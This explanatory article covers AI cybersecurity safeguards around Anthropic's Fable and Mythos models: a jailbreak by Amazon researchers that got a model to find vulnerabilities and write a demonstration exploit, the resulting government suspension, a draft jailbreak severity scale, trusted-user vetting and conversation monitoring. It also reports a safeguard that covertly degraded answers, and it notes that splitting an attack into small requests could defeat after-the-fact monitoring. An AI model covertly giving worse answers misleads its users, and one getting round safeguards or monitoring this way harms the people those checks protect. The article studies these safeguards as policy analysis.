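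Anthropic loosened the cybersecurity safeguards in Fable 5.1, released on September 1. According to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its programming tool will see about 60% fewer interventions per session. The classifier became more precise, but part of the reduction comes from allowing the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5 often refused to do. Requests for penetration testing and exploit writing still go to a weaker model.

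Comparing the two versions of the model also gives a rough measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. paddo interprets the gap of 5.1 percentage points as the effect of cybersecurity safeguards on unrelated tasks, though some of it could be ordinary variation between runs. The later 5.2 versions were only 0.7 points apart, but that was on a different test, of scientific tasks, so the smaller gap doesn't establish whether the safeguards had improved.

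### Safeguards that users couldn't see

When a request seemed aimed at developing a frontier AI model, one of Fable 5's original safeguards made the answer less effective without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The company argued that the restriction avoided helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

Developers have reason to hide a safeguard from a determined adversary. If he sees a fallback, he knows his wording failed and can change it and try again, but if the fallback is hidden, he may waste days on bad answers. Zhang and colleagues made a similar argument about plausible wrong answers.

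Once users know that the developer sometimes deliberately makes the model give worse answers, they can't tell whether a disappointing answer is due to a mistake, a hard problem or a safeguard. This doubt could extend beyond the 0.03% of traffic affected to users whose requests were never affected. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). He argued that a company worried about AI speeding up AI research should stop using its own best model for that research and let everyone else use it.

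Anthropic backed down on the secrecy within about a day of the launch but kept the restriction. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's statement to *Wired*: "We made the wrong tradeoff." Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction too.

### The suspension of June 2026

Two days after that launch, a dispute over how much a jailbreak matters reached the White House. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems* says Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first. Amazon called administration officials on the evening of June 11, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least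 five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was given 90 minutes in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down, with no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. a letter arrived placing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. The controls barred all foreign nationals from using the models, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign staff.

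Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it had blocked all users from Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws. The company had said at launch that it couldn't rule out jailbreaks. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no leading developer could release anything. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process with clear rules.

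Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tested whether other models could reproduce the Amazon findings. Several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. An attacker who lost access to Fable 5 on June 12 could therefore have done the same work with another model.

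This is a strong argument about the flaws in the report, but a method that finds easy flaws might also find hard ones when someone points it at a harder program. To rule that out, testers would need to try the method on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic says the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its published comparison covers only what Amazon found.

The government's side comes mostly from people who spoke to Axios anonymously. One official said other models posed no comparable threat because they didn't reach the level Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said there would have been no controls if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said publicly that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak. The company was already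 in conflict with the administration, since the Pentagon had named it a supply-chain risk after arguments over surveillance and autonomous weapons. It is hard to tell how much this conflict influenced the decision.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and thought the response to it was disproportionate. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions defenders ask, and that defenders need AI that answers them. Another person who spoke to Axios called the episode a "de-facto licensing regime" and feared that companies would avoid releasing anything that might annoy the White House.

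On June 26 the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" in the talks. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with its new classifier against the Amazon technique. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and to warn it quickly about serious jailbreaks.

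Two months later, Fable 5.1 could search source code for vulnerabilities without a jailbreak, although it still couldn't write exploits for them. Most of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do was now a standard feature, which supports Moussouris's view that the behaviour was ordinary defensive work.

Nationality was a poor way to separate dangerous users from safe ones. The controls shut out engineers at Anthropic and the security staff of allied governments, while an American with bad intentions would have kept access if the company had been able to check passports. Axios reported that Anthropic was already blocking foreign adversaries before the order.

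### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that a company and a government had no shared way to rate how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic is developing a shared severity scale for cybersecurity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

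A jailbreak gets a score on each of four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has, including weaker AI models.
- Breadth is how many different targets or tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and prompting skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

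The scores add up to a provisional level. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Reviewers can raise the final level but not lower it.

Here are two invented jailbreaks, scored as if every axis ran from 0 to 4, as capability gain does. The first is a sentence from a public forum that makes a model list flaws that free scanners already detect. The second is a secret method that took specialists months to develop. After many retries, it gets the model to write working attacks that few human experts could produce, against several kinds of banking system.

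| | Forum sentence | Secret method |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 4 |
| Breadth | 4 | 3 |
| Ease of weaponisation | 4 | 1 |
| Discoverability | 4 | 0 |
| Sum | 12, but scoring stops at the first axis | 8 |
| Result | CJS-0 | Depends on where the bands fall; reviewers can raise it |

Without the rule about zero capability gain, the harmless sentence would outrank the dangerous secret method. The rule fixes only that extreme case. A public trick that gives beginners slight help with a few tasks might score 10 (1 + 1 + 4 + 4) and still outrank the secret method.

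That order may be right for cumulative harm. The levels rise by multiples, so adding scores is roughly like multiplying the harm one user can do by the number of people able to do it. Thousands of people could use the public trick, and perhaps five could use the secret method. The number of users matters much less for single-event harm, because one of those five may be enough to cause it. To account for this, Anthropic's draft gives reviewers discretion to raise the level, for example if a single output is dangerous enough to warrant a response by itself, or if the developer cannot fix the problem quickly.

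On this scale, the Amazon jailbreak would probably be rated CJS-0, since Anthropic found that other models could do the same things. The rating therefore depends largely on who measures the capability gain, and a developer whose product might be suspended has an interest in a low score. The scale would settle more disputes if an outside body such as CAISI ran the comparison with other models.

### Letting trusted users through

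A person reviewing applications can sometimes tell a penetration tester from an attacker, which a classifier can't do. Anthropic has two programmes for this, the Cyber Verification Program for security professionals and the Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists and medical researchers. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access in the cyber programme, so that a team can apply for only as much as its work requires. Before the expansion in October, the programme offered reduced safeguards only on Anthropic's less powerful models. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) covered the change for insurers.

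OpenAI has taken a similar approach since February 2026, when it introduced a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. It also has a separate model for security work, GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists GPT-6 Cyber at 61% and Mythos 5.2 at 76.3% on a test of simulated attacks, but the companies used different tasks, so the scores are weak evidence of which model would be more dangerous if misused.

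Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on November 9, describes the same arrangement. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, while organisations doing security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos 5.2. The two models again cost the same, so access to Mythos 5.2 depends on vetting rather than price.

Vetting suits people who work for recognisable institutions. According to an earlier description of how Anthropic chose users to exempt from its classifiers, staff considered whether the organisation was legitimate, whether it followed Anthropic's policies and how well it protected its computers. A freelancer who hunts for software flaws from home would have trouble meeting the first criterion and perhaps the third. A small hospital with one overworked technician might also have trouble, although it needs the help more than a bank does.

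A defender's access can also depend on their country. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only American organisations could use it, and Anthropic needed to work with the US government before it could admit others. People excluded from the programmes may turn to open-weight models, as Hugging Face did after its break-in.

Each organisation admitted to the programme gives thieves another place to steal access. Suppose that 50 organisations have 20 accounts each, and that thieves take over one account in 10,000 each year. The chance of at least one theft in a year is about 10%, and it rises to about 86% if the programme grows to 1,000 organisations. One or two stolen accounts would hardly matter for everyday fraud but could matter for a catastrophe, so each expansion should come with better account protection.

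Criminals have already used stolen API keys for weeks at a time and tried to reach an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch for leaked credentials. It also keeps cybersecurity safeguards on biologists' accounts in its life sciences programme, which limits what a thief would gain. These measures do little against a trusted user who is the attacker, as the FBI believed Bruce Ivins was.

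The remaining protection is monitoring trusted users. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the cyber programme as giving specialists models without the usual filters in exchange for closer monitoring. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began keeping all customers' conversations for 30 days, including those of businesses that had previously paid for a service that kept nothing. It promised not to train models on the conversations, to log each time an employee viewed one, and to delete nearly all of them after the 30 days.

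Many companies have good reasons to dislike this. A security firm's conversations may describe unrepaired holes in its clients' systems, and a drug company's may contain unpublished research, so stored conversations are worth stealing. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* also warns that safety monitoring may now give governments some visibility.

Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards tool runs automated checks on data in the customer's own cloud, and by default the customer's staff review anything suspicious. This solves much of the privacy problem, but it relies on the customer being honest and secure. If the attacker is an employee, a colleague may review his conversations. An attacker who has broken into the customer's systems might be able to delete the records.

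Until the tool is ready, security customers who already had an agreement that Anthropic would keep none of their data can keep that agreement when they use Mythos 5.2. These customers have Anthropic's strongest hacking model with reduced safeguards, and the company stores no record of what they ask. Automated checks may still stop an obvious crime as it happens. But if someone took over one of these accounts and split an attack into many small requests, Anthropic's investigators would have no conversations to piece together afterwards.
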